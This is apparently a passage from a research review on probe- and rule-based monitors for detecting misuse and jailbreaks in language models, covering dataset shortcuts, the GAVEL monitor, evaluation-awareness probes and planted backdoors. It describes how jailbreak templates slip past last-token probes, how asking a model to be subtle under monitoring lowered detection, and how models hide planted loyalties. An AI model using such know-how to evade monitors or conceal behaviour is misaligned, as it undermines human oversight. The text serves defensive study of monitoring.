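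Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, looked for shortcuts in a much larger mixture of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, which covered jailbreaks, harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in documents, and ordinary text. A classifier using the activations correctly identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time. This makes shortcuts easy to learn, because several datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, and a probe that identifies such a dataset can label all its prompts correctly.

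Fomin's linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when its training data included prompts from every dataset. When Fomin withheld one whole dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912, and across four models the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. On withheld datasets, the Llama probe caught only 43% of HarmBench prompts and wrongly flagged 17% of ordinary business emails. Results also varied between models in ways that could not be predicted from the familiar data. A probe on a small Qwen model detected none of the prompts in one dataset of attacks on AI agents, while the Llama probe caught 99% of them.

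Fomin's experiments don't establish that dataset recognition causes this gap. Fomin identified 14 SAE features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but removing them from a probe on SAE features changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated. Removing the 16 directions that best predicted a prompt's dataset made detection on withheld datasets slightly worse overall, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to overlap with those that indicate harm, so a developer can't remove the shortcuts this way without also weakening harm detection.

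### Absent signals and missed signals

A probe can fail on a new kind of prompt for two reasons. The activations it reads may contain nothing that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, in which case no probe on those activations can succeed. Or the activations may contain the difference but the probe misses it, because it learned the wrong direction, read the wrong token or could only draw a straight boundary. A developer can fix the second problem with different training data or a different probe design, but the first requires other activations or another kind of defence.

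Poor results from a linear probe may mean only that the information is hard to extract linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case from research on grammar in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes did.

Wang and colleagues asked three of their models directly whether each prompt was malicious, to check whether the models had this information. The models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on AdvBench and HarmBench, where the probes had failed. The researchers concluded that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use this understanding.

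That conclusion is plausible, but asking the question changes what the model computes. A model may compute whether a request is malicious only when asked, so the answer could be absent from the activation that the probe read. The researchers also did not ask the models about the harmless rewrites or the XSTest questions, so we don't know whether direct questioning would avoid the probes' false alarms.

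David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, combined the two approaches. They added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the input, and had the probe read the last token of that instruction. They then removed the instruction from the model's working memory so that it didn't change the answer to the user. On datasets not used in training, adding the instruction raised the probe's AUROC by up to about 4 points. The gain was clear on Llama and Gemma but small on Qwen, where the probe already had little room to improve.

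Asking the model for one of two meaningless labels, "A" or "B", improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign". Adding an instruction to read the message carefully did not help on Llama. Asking the model to classify seems to make its activations easier for a probe to use, whatever the categories are. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness as such, but their result shows that an ordinary probe misses some usable information.

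Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, provides a clearer example of a missed signal. Researchers often train probes for this on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) covered all four combinations of format and purpose by adding conversational text from a test dataset and chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions.

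A probe trained in the usual way misclassified 94.5% of the rewritten chat messages as evaluations and detected none of the conversational test items. When Devbunova trained the same kind of probe on all four cells, it misclassified only 7.2% of the chat messages and detected every conversational test item. The model and the layer were the same, so the activations already contained the necessary information. Similarly, in the imaginary example, with equal numbers of prompts in all four cells, the commands cancel out of the difference in means, which becomes (1, 0), the direction for harmfulness alone.

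Devbunova's second result is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts. The probe may have learned to recognise each source rather than evaluations in general. The training prompts also covered every cell, so the test included no unseen combinations.

More examples of the same kind would not have fixed the first probe. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) placed identical tasks inside 36 pairs of framings, one announcing an evaluation and the other suggesting ordinary use, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each pair. Directions computed from the same pair of framings but different tasks were practically identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of only 0.37. These directions concern evaluations, but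 developers compute refusal directions by the same method, and Yu and colleagues had already found that their refusal direction depended partly on the style of the instructions used to compute it. A developer who wants a direction that holds up under new wording would therefore gain more from varying the framings than from adding a thousand examples in one framing.

### Jailbreaks that a last-token probe misses

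Wang and colleagues mostly tested plain requests. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes on jailbreaks that surround a request the probe would otherwise catch. The probes followed the design of SafeSwitch, in which a probe reads the last token of the prompt and controls a second component that makes the model refuse. If the probe misses an attack, the second component never runs.

Doda trained the probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, with no jailbreaks. Doda then tested them on harmful requests from the SorryBench benchmark, first on their own and then inside published jailbreak templates, which gave 900 jailbroken prompts. This is close to a compositional split, because the probes were trained to detect harmful requests but were not trained on the jailbreak text around those requests. The table shows the percentage of prompts flagged by these probes and by a second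 detector, which reads the whole sequence of tokens.

| Model | Plain harmful requests, last-token probe | Jailbroken requests, last-token probe | Harmless XSTest prompts, last-token probe | Jailbroken requests, sequence detector | Harmless XSTest prompts, sequence detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 23.0 | 98.1 | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 32.5 | 97.0 | 15.0 |
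| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 36.0 | 97.0 | 6.0 |

The last-token probes missed between 13% and 36% of the jailbroken requests. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but the probes already flagged about a quarter to a third of the harmless XSTest prompts. They did better on plain requests, even from unfamiliar datasets, catching at least 96% of those in AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes of Wang and colleagues, which were trained on different data, caught far fewer.

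Doda tested whether the probes were too small. Each one reduces an activation to 64 numbers before classifying it, so it can use only 64 directions and their combinations. Doda widened this step in stages to 1,024 numbers. Detection of jailbroken requests rose from 72% to 78% on Llama, hardly changed on Mistral and fell from 64% to 56% on OLMo. A wider probe can use more directions, but it is still trained only to separate plain harmful prompts from plain harmless ones. Those examples don't show which of the extra directions will matter when a jailbreak surrounds the request.

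To locate the missed jailbreaks in activation space, Doda measured how much of a given direction the probe can read:

E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

Here Πd is the part of direction d that lies within the probe's 64 directions, so E(d) is 0 if none of d lies within them and 1 if all of it does. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so E would average 64/4,096, or about 1.6%, for a random direction. On the three models, E was between 9% and 13% for the direction from plain harmless to plain harmful prompts, but only 2.4% to 3.5% for the direction from plain harmless prompts to missed jailbreaks. The missed jailbreaks therefore differed from harmless prompts almost entirely in directions that the probe doesn't use.

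Some of that difference must come from the jailbreak text itself, because a harmless request inside the same template would also differ from a plain harmless prompt. The low figure therefore does not show that the probe missed a sign of harm.

Doda also compared the jailbreaks that the probe caught with those it missed. Within the probe's 64 directions, the difference between the two groups pointed largely along the plain harmful direction, with cosine similarities of 0.68 to 0.78. The probe caught jailbroken requests whose activations still resembled those of plain harmful prompts and missed those whose activations had moved away. This alignment is partly automatic, because the probe's own score determines which jailbreaks count as caught. The comparison describes how the probe fails more than it explains why some templates move the activations further than others.

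The signal might still be present at earlier tokens even if it is weak at the last one. Doda found the original request word for word in 35% to 55% of the missed jailbreaks, depending on the model. In all of these, the probe's score was high somewhere in the request and low at the end of the prompt. On Llama, the average score was 0.998 at the request's highest-scoring token and 0.174 at the last token of the prompt.

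However, these high scores are weak evidence. A detector that flags any prompt with a high-scoring token catches every jailbreak but also flags every harmless XSTest prompt. Doda trained the probes only on last tokens, so a high score in the middle of a prompt can't be interpreted reliably. The request usually could not be found in more than half of the missed jailbreaks, so the test provides no evidence about those.

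The sequence detector in the table was an attempt to use the earlier tokens more carefully. It compresses each token's activation to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences, one to plain harmful prompts and one to plain harmless prompts. A new prompt with T tokens and compressed activations z₁ to z_T gets the score

s = (1/T) · [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)]

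which is positive if the sequence looks more like those of harmful prompts. This detector caught 90% to 94% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed, and raised fewer false alarms on XSTest. It learned from the same plain prompts and had no jailbreaks to train on, so a different readout of the same model made a large difference.

Doda presents the detector as a diagnostic tool, not a finished defence. The experiment again lacks harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, so we can't tell whether the detector found the harmful request or just reacted to long, unusual text. XSTest prompts don't settle the question because they are short and direct. Within each test set, longer prompts had only weakly to moderately higher scores on most models, but the difference in length between the sets is much greater and could still affect the scores. The experiment makes a missed signal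 likely for these jailbreaks, but a proper test would need to include the missing comparison.

### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would work. They built a dataset of 10,800 attempts from 300 harmful prompts and 35 attack methods, ran the attempts on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and used an automated judge to label each one a success or a failure. The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

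When training and test data included the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and withheld one at a time from training. Average accuracy on attempts using the withheld method ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and some individual results were worse than guessing. Non-linear probes did not generalise reliably either. The best averages, 74% to 79%, came from Ministral 8B, which the researchers describe as having no safety fine-tuning.

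The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. This is evidence against the simplest version of the shared-mechanism argument, in which every jailbreak works by suppressing the same refusal feature. If that were true, a probe that had learned to recognise this suppression should have recognised it in a new method too. The researchers do not rule out a universal feature that their probes could not capture.

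The probe's classification threshold may also explain part of the poor transfer. The training data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, but real success rates differed greatly between methods. On Ministral, the median method worked 26% of the time and the best more than 90%. A threshold set on balanced data can misclassify many attempts from a new method with a very different success rate, even if the probe ranks those attempts fairly well.

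Predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed is also a different task from detecting harmful intent. Every prompt in this dataset contains a harmful request, so a perfect intent detector would flag them all and do no better than chance at separating successful jailbreaks from failed ones. The poor transfer that Kirch and colleagues found therefore does not rule out an intent detector that works on all 35 methods. Intent is usually the more useful target for misuse monitoring, because a user whose early attempts fail may succeed later.

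## The view that detectors should be assembled from separate concepts

Devbunova's probe worked well once its training data covered every combination of format and purpose, but there were only four combinations. With 23 concepts there are 1,771 combinations of three, and 300 examples of each would require more than half a million texts, whereas 300 examples of each concept would require only 6,900. Some researchers therefore train a detector to recognise simple concepts separately and write down the forbidden combinations as rules. A rule against tax scams, for instance, might forbid a model from threatening someone while discussing taxes.

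Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, built a monitor on this principle. They argue that detectors trained on broad categories raise too many false alarms, so that a detector meant to stop racist content also flags harmless discussions of ethnic cultures. In slides for the same work, Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the labels "harmful" and "harmless", which they say are too coarse to capture the combinations of smaller patterns that produce harmful behaviour. If so, many new kinds of misuse will be new combinations of ordinary model behaviours, and a one-line logical rule can cover a combination even if nobody has an example of it.

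The approach also suits policies such as Anthropic's rule against looking for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. A rule-based monitor needs one detector for looking for vulnerabilities and another for compiled programs. Its policy can be changed by editing a line of text, whereas an ordinary probe would need new labels each time.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that detectors struggle to apply rules themselves. It tested guard models and activation probes that check text against written regulations. Deleting the regulation or replacing it with an unrelated one left accuracy unchanged for all of them. Some of the guards never receive the regulation, so their results are only weak evidence that detectors can't apply rules. But one guard that did receive it cited the right clause 91% to 95% of the time and still barely changed its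 verdict when the researchers swapped that clause for one permitting the behaviour. In a system like GAVEL, the detector only reports which concepts are present and ordinary program code applies the rule, so if the rule changes, the code is certain to apply the new one. The paper did not test such a system.

### How GAVEL works

GAVEL's basic unit is the cognitive element, which is something recognisable that a model is doing or discussing at a particular token. Its vocabulary contains 23 elements. Seven are directives to the user, such as telling them to click a link, and three are tasks, such as creating content. Six are behaviours, such as making threats or posing as a human, and seven are topics, such as taxation.

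For each element, GPT-4.1 wrote 300 short texts that express it. The researchers then told the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the named element, and recorded its activations on the tokens it wrote. These activations were easier to classify than those from the texts alone, or from an instruction to revise that did not name the element. Because the instruction names the element, a classifier could learn to recognise a model that has just read the word "threat" instead of one that is making a threat. However, GAVEL also does well on dialogues without this instruction, so it must have learned more than that.

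The activations in question are attention outputs. In each layer, the attention mechanism gathers information from earlier tokens, and then a second component, the MLP, processes each token separately. For token t, GAVEL joins the attention outputs a from a block of middle and later layers into one long vector. In Mistral 7B, the main test model, this is roughly

r_t = [a_t(layer 13), a_t(layer 14), …, a_t(layer 26)]

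A small recurrent neural network reads these vectors in segments of five tokens and returns 23 probabilities, one for each element. The probabilities do not have to sum to 1, so several elements can be active at once. During training, however, each label is 1 for the element that the text was written to express and 0 for the other 22.

While the model answers a user, GAVEL keeps a presence vector s. The entry for an element is 1 if it has exceeded its threshold at any token in a window, and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, the window usually covered the whole conversation.

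The last component is the rule, a formula that joins elements with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing information or opening malicious links, reads

creating content AND (asking for a click OR asking for access OR personal information)

Suppose a user has the model write a fake notice from a bank. "Creating content" exceeds its threshold at the 12th token, but nothing in the brackets is active yet, so the rule does not fire. At the 60th token, the model writes an instruction to click a link. Both parts of the rule are now true, and the system can stop the model, replace its answer or steer it. The monitor's operator can also look up which elements fired, and at which tokens. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection, which increased the model's time per token by less than 1%. Their formal version of this rule has "provide or give" where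 the readable version has "access", a small error of a kind that is easy to make when writing rules by hand.

### Results on nine kinds of misuse

GPT-4.1 also wrote 150 test dialogues for each of nine kinds of misuse, and the team set aside 50 of each kind for choosing thresholds. For each kind, they added 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The table shows the percentage of misuse dialogues caught and of harmless conversations wrongly flagged by GAVEL and by GPT-4 reading the text with the same definitions.

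| Misuse | What the rule requires | GAVEL caught | GAVEL false alarms | GPT-4 caught | GPT-4 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Creating content AND (click OR provide OR personal information) | 95 | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| Database attack (SQL injection) | Writing a query AND incorrect query syntax | 89 | 0 | 99 | 9 |
| Reinforcing delusions | Conspiratorial talk AND (emotional engagement OR posing as human OR sycophancy) | 90 | 1 | 90 | 0 |
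| Anti-LGBTQ content | Creating content AND LGBTQ+ topics AND (threats OR hate speech) | 100 | 0 | 97 | 3 |
| Election propaganda | Creating content AND electoral politics | 99 | 1 | 85 | 30 |
| Racist content | Creating content AND ethnic or racial identity AND (threats OR hate speech) | 99 | 2 | 97 | 5 |
| Tax scam | Threats AND taxation | 86 | 0 | 96 | 2 |
| Romance scam | Emotional engagement AND (any directive OR payment tools) AND (building trust OR posing as human) | 100 | 1 | 95 | 0 |
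| Online shopping scam | Personal information AND payment tools AND any directive | 90 | 4 | 87 | 2 |

GAVEL and GPT-4 both caught about 94% on average, and GAVEL raised fewer false alarms. The samples are small for rare events, so even zero false alarms in 500 harmless conversations would show only, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is below about 0.6%, or 6,000 per million. The rates also vary between the paper's experiments. GAVEL's false positive rate for shopping scams is 4% in this experiment, 0% in the comparison with other defences and 14% in the experiment that compares types of activation.

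GAVEL had the highest average balanced accuracy in a comparison with eight other defences on Mistral 7B. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations passed. GAVEL scored 96%, against 93% for Llama Guard 4, a text classifier from Meta, and between 55% and 69% for the OpenAI and Google moderation services. Some of these tools were unlikely to do well on this test. Google's service, for example, scores toxicity, and a polite scam may contain none.

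The most informative comparison was with a classifier that also used attention outputs but learned the nine kinds of misuse directly, from 1,000 complete dialogues of each. Its balanced accuracy was 92%, and it flagged 7% of the related harmless conversations, including 35% of those related to phishing. But it was trained only on misuse. A developer would normally include harmless examples, as Anthropic did for its probes, and the study does not show whether GAVEL would still outperform a probe trained that way.

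On ordinary conversations, however, GAVEL did worse than the classifier trained on whole misuse dialogues. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a collection of exchanges with an AI assistant, and 0.8% of everyday dialogues from another dataset, while the classifier flagged 3% and 0%. At 8.8%, GAVEL would raise 88,000 false alarms per million conversations, whereas Anthropic's system would have refused about 500. GAVEL's rules may partly explain the false alarms. People often ask assistants to write things, and a newsletter that tells readers to click a link to register satisfies the phishing rule exactly.

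GPT-4 had the same problem with elections. With the rule definitions, it caught 85% of the propaganda dialogues, up from 66% without them, but it also flagged 30% of the harmless ones, up from none. Taken literally, the rule forbids creating any content about electoral politics, including a neutral guide to voting.

Detectors worked much better with attention outputs than with MLP outputs, averaging 95.5% detection across the nine rules compared with 82.3%. More than half of that difference comes from racist content, where the detection rate was 100% with attention outputs and 31% with MLP outputs. Detectors using MLP outputs also raised false alarms on 20% of a general harmless set, compared with 1% for those using attention outputs.

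The element texts and rules can be reused across models, but each model needs its own recorded activations and classifier. GAVEL also worked on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, though activations were noisier in some of the smaller or weaker models.

Tests in other languages give the best evidence that the elements do not depend on particular words. Although all the element texts were in English, GAVEL caught between 86% and 98% of Spanish and Mandarin dialogues for the four kinds of misuse tested, with at most 2% false alarms. Phishing detection fell from 95% in English to 86% in Mandarin, but tax scam detection rose from 86% to 98%.

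The team then tried three ways of hiding misuse. The first surrounded harmful text with a lot of harmless text. GAVEL still caught between 86% and 100%, while GPT-4 fell to between 0% and 55%. The second tried to override the monitoring model's instructions, and GAVEL's detection rates again hardly changed. Neither attack is a hard test for GAVEL, because it has no instructions to override and an element detected at any token stays in the presence vector however much text surrounds it.

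The third attack, which told the model that a monitor was watching and asked it to be subtle, is the study's closest test of paraphrase. GAVEL's detection rate rose for some rules, such as shopping scams, but fell from 86% to 71% for tax scams. The rewritten tax scams were still recognisable, since GPT-4 caught 91% of them with the rule definitions and all of them without. GAVEL most likely missed more of them because many no longer contained an open threat, which its rule requires.

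### Elements trained apart and found together

Training each element separately makes sense only if the classifier can still recognise elements when they occur together. Rozenfeld and colleagues say it can, because 54% of the malicious dialogues it detected contained tokens with several active elements. An appendix gives the same percentage for a different set, all the conversations in the evaluation, including harmless ones.

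Neither version gives the miss rate on combinations. If the classifier detects 54 dialogues with overlapping elements and 46 without, the share is 54% whether it missed no overlapping dialogues or 500. The count also relies on the classifier's own output, without independent labels for the tokens. If the classifier wrongly labelled every token that contained a compliment as "building trust", the percentage would rise.

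In the other 46% of dialogues, GAVEL must have found the elements at different tokens, because each of the nine rules needs at least two elements. A high detection rate for a rule can therefore come from a classifier that handles one element at a time. Measuring the effect of overlap would require labelling the tokens where, for example, a threat and a tax demand coincide, then comparing how often the classifier detects the threat there with how often it detects threats about other subjects. The result would depend partly on whether a model's activations combine concepts additively.

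Detection rates for complete rules are better evidence, because the classifier wasn't trained on dialogues that deliberately combined the elements. They still aren't a test on unseen combinations, because the researchers chose the thresholds partly using the 50 misuse dialogues set aside for each rule, which contain the same combinations as the test dialogues and come from the same generator.

A rule later added to GAVEL targeted covert marketing in medical advice, a subtle form of misuse. It required healthcare AND (deception OR promotion) AND (building trust OR role playing). GAVEL caught 72.8% of these dialogues with a 1% false alarm rate, while GPT-4, judging only the text, caught 24.4%.

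The training labels could also make overlapping elements harder to detect. One of the paper's sample texts for "making a threat" demands money and warns readers that they will regret not paying, but its label marks every element except the threat as absent. Image researchers have studied this way of labelling, where annotators name one object per picture and training treats all others as absent. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) found that even a few labels that wrongly mark objects as absent can significantly reduce performance. According to *Large Loss Matters in Weakly Supervised Multi-Label Classification* (2022), a network learns the correct labels first and memorises the wrong ones later, so stopping training early might help. The problem should affect GAVEL's texts less than photographs, because GPT-4.1 wrote each text to isolate one element, but the threat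 example shows that isolation is not always possible.

### The arithmetic of AND

A rule that joins elements with AND fires only if the detector reports all of them. Take a rule with three required elements, and suppose that the detector catches each one 95.5% of the time when it is present and falsely reports it in 5% of conversations when it is absent. The 95.5% is GAVEL's average for complete rules, borrowed here for illustration. Its individual parts must do at least as well as that. If the errors are independent, then

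chance of catching all three = 0.955 × 0.955 × 0.955 = 87.1%

chance of falsely reporting all three = 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

The miss rate nearly triples, from 4.5% to 12.9%, but false alarms become 400 times rarer. This is a very good trade-off where misuse is rare, as it is on most public services.

The assumption that the errors are independent is weak, and it matters much more for false alarms than for misses. If nothing is known about how the errors are related, the chance of catching all three elements could be between 86.5% and 95.5%, and the chance of falsely reporting all three could be between 0 and 5%.

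The errors are likely to be correlated. One classifier produces all the probabilities from the same activations, so an unusual text can raise or lower many of them at once. Subjects also occur together in ordinary writing. For example, a genuine refund involves personal details, a payment method and instructions to the customer, which together meet all the requirements of the shopping scam rule. This rule had the highest false positive rate of the nine rules in two of the paper's three experiments.

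Even if errors are independent, the false positive rate is 0.0125% only for conversations that contain none of the three elements. Harmless conversations that resemble misuse usually contain some of them. If a conversation contains two, the detector finds both 91.2% of the time and wrongly finds the third 5% of the time, so the false positive rate is 0.912 × 0.05, or about 4.6%. Adding conditions therefore greatly reduces false positives on unrelated conversations but barely reduces them on harmless ones that closely resemble misuse.

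Joining alternatives with OR has the opposite effect. If a harmless article contains none of the three bracketed elements of the phishing rule, the chance that at least one is falsely detected is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Since the model really is creating content, the rule fires on about 13.6% of such articles.

The long window adds to the problem. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studies what happens when a monitor has many opportunities to raise an alarm about one task. If each of n opportunities has a false alarm rate p, and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

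1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a false-positive rate of p = 5% and n = 10 independent opportunities, the chance of at least one false positive is 40.1%. GAVEL marks an element as present if it exceeds its threshold anywhere in the window. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.01% per segment, it would therefore falsely mark a given element as present in 9.5% of 1,000-segment conversations if segments were independent. Neighbouring segments resemble each other, so the real increase would be smaller. Gao shows that without independence, the rate lies between p and n × p.

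A window that covers the whole conversation can also combine unrelated requests. A user might ask for a short article in the morning and for help with a form containing an address and date of birth in the afternoon. Together these satisfy the phishing rule. A shorter window would prevent that, but it would miss romance scams, in which the scammer builds trust over many exchanges before asking for money. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave better windows to future work.

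In GAVEL's results, rules with more required parts were not generally worse at catching misuse. Rules with three parts caught 90% to 100% of it, and rules with two caught 86% to 99%. Some parts are easy to satisfy because they offer many alternatives, and some elements are easier to detect than others. Three independent parts, each caught 90% of the time, would all be caught 73% of the time, and the medical marketing rule behaves more as this calculation would predict.

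### Foreseeing the rule

GAVEL removes the need to collect examples of a forbidden combination, but someone still has to think of the combination. If scammers start posing as delivery companies, a developer can write a new rule from existing elements in minutes, without retraining anything. Until someone writes that rule, the scam gets through unless an existing rule covers it.

The team proposes that developers share rules and elements, as security companies already do with detection rules for malware. They also built a tool that uses language models to write the rules, elements and training texts from a description of the misuse. On samples from existing safety benchmarks, the resulting rules caught 97% of political risks, 91% and 98% of two kinds of hate speech, and 76% of phishing requests. The paper gives no false positive rates for these tests, so the rules might be too broad. Because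 the tool starts from a scenario that a person has described, it speeds up writing rules more than discovering new threats.

A detector assembled from separate concepts can also miss harms outside its vocabulary. None of the 23 elements concerns explosives, poisons or malware, so a conversation about making a bomb would probably satisfy no rule unless it contained other listed elements. Adding the missing element means writing new texts and retraining the classifier. An ordinary misuse probe might flag an unfamiliar harm because it may have learned something about harmful requests in general, although Wang and colleagues found that this often fails.

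An attacker who knows the rules could also achieve the same end without one of the required elements. This may be easier than Rozenfeld and colleagues expect. They reason that the misuse depends on these elements, so a tax scam without a threat should not frighten anyone. But in their own test, a simple instruction to be subtle, from an attacker with no access to GAVEL, raised the share of missed tax scams from 14% to 29%. A developer could respond by replacing "threats" with "threats OR building trust", but the new rule could then flag an accountant's chatbot, which also builds trust while it discusses taxes. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave attacks on the elements themselves to future work. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* still described GAVEL as a research project in July 2026, shortly before a presentation at the Black Hat security conference.

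## The view that known examples cannot cover every new failure

A GAVEL rule catches only combinations that someone foresaw, and a probe learns only from failures that someone collected. Some researchers think the problem goes beyond these designs, because a model can receive far more kinds of input than a developer can sample. A method fitted to known examples may therefore fail on other inputs.

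### Failures outside the dataset

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies this argument to interpretability tools in general. Most of these tools work by running a dataset through the model, so they can only describe how it responds to features in that dataset. This weakens a common justification for the tools, that they can reveal how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. If an image classifier goes wrong whenever a fork is in the picture, and the dataset has no forks, analysing the dataset will not reveal the fault. A user who has pictures of forks could find the fault without these tools, by checking how the model classifies the pictures.

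Feature synthesis constructs inputs from scratch instead of taking them from a dataset, for example by adjusting an image until the model strongly predicts a chosen class. To test such tools, the team planted 12 faults, called trojans, in an image classifier. Each trojan made the classifier give a particular wrong answer when an image contained a trigger. The triggers were four small patches, four everyday objects and four visual styles, such as wood grain. One trojan made the classifier label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Four of the trojans depended on a combination of trigger and subject. For example, the classifier labelled a red wolf with a strawberry patch as a goose, but the team trained it to ignore the same patch on other subjects.

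The team tested 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. Even on images that contained the trigger patches, most tools struggled to locate the patches better than a simple edge detector. The team also ran nine synthesis tools without any triggered images and showed the results to 1,000 people, who picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People chose correctly no more than half the time with any single tool, and no tool worked reliably for style triggers.

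Tools for image models have improved since then. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which one entry set a new record on the same benchmark, where the best earlier tool had a success rate of 49%. Entrants also tried to identify four secret object triggers without a list of options. Two of the five entries found all four, but style triggers remained hard to find.

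These searches started with information that a developer looking for an unknown failure would not have. The researchers knew which wrong answer each trojan produced, so the tools could search for inputs that led to it. The two methods that found every secret trigger also compared the faulty classifier with a clean one. If a language model's weaknesses come from its ordinary training, there is no clean copy to compare it with.

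For language models, a similar approach is to have a second model write new prompts. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* on 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that the models do not disclose when asked directly. The most effective auditing tools used other models to generate varied prompts. But success depended heavily on how the model was trained to have the behaviour. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations.

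SAE features can make the search for missing examples more systematic. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a procedure that starts from written descriptions of features, generates prompts to match, and keeps those that activate the intended feature. It measures progress by

coverage = (target features that at least one example activates) / (all target features)

If a dataset activates 150 of 200 target features, its coverage is 75%. Adding a thousand prompts that activate the same 150 features would leave coverage at 75%, however different the prompts looked. The SAE also learned its features from data, so a dataset could cover every feature on the list and still miss concepts that aren't on it. *Less is Enough* (2026) has a similar limitation. It compared a synthetic dataset with 8,637 examples from an existing one and found that the synthetic dataset lacked 214 features relevant to detecting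 toxic text. This method can't find a feature that is missing from both.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) tested dataset dependence in language models more directly, using planted triggers that make a model answer in French or German. SAEs trained on text that never contained the trigger still learned features for switching languages. Without the trigger, steering with one feature produced French in 91% of cases, and steering with another produced German in 93%. But the features did not reveal how the trigger caused the switch, which the researchers could identify only by comparing text with and without the trigger. One weakness of the test is that the trigger nearly stopped working when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the model's activations, producing French only 16% of the time and never producing German.

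The same experiment suggests a reply to the argument from dataset dependence. A monitor may only need to notice the effect of an unknown trigger, not find the trigger itself. A developer who had never seen the trigger could still have used the language features to detect an unexpected switch to French. Similarly, Anthropic's probe caught most attacks from red-teamers whose work was not in its training data, and ReFAT, which trains models on simulated changes to their activations, made them more resistant to attacks that were not run during training.

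If this reply is right, a developer's examples need to cover the kinds of harm that matter, but not every way of disguising them. The reply does not apply to harms that nobody thought to include, and it fails if a disguise changes the activations that the detector reads, as happened with Doda's last-token probes.

### Explanations that fit only familiar data

A correct explanation of how a model computes its answers should apply even to inputs missing from a developer's dataset. But researchers usually explain a model by simplifying it, for instance by keeping only the few directions along which its activations vary most. The simplified version may behave like the original on familiar data but not on new data.

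Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested for this problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small two-layer language models on strings of nested brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this with attention, which compares a "query" vector for the current token with a "key" vector for each earlier token and takes most of its information from the best matches.

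The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. The first kept only the directions in which the keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training strings. The second replaced each key and query with the centre of its nearest cluster. The third, which used no data, made the model attend only to the best match.

A simplified model that kept only four directions matched the original model's predictions almost 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, it often gave different answers, while the original was still nearly perfect. The original was about 75% accurate on nesting deeper than in training, and a version with eight directions failed on some strings with 11 or 12 levels that the original handled correctly. A version that attended only to the best match reproduced the original's behaviour well except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly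 more accurate. An explanation based on a simplified model can therefore make the real model look either less or more reliable than it is.

A close match on familiar data can be misleading. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, with variances of 9 and 0.09 in the training data. Keeping only the first preserves 99% of the variance. If the model uses the first number for familiar inputs and the second for certain new ones, the simplified version will work very well on the familiar inputs but be useless on those new ones. Something similar may have happened with the brackets, where the simplified vectors still showed whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth but seem to have lost finer details that the model needed for new strings.

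The problem also appeared in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) changed the predictions more often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The effect was strongest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. For one head, agreement with the original predictions fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. But Java functions with deeper nesting than in training showed no noticeable gap, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. Simplified explanations therefore seem most likely to fail on new data when the task needs precise copying or matching.

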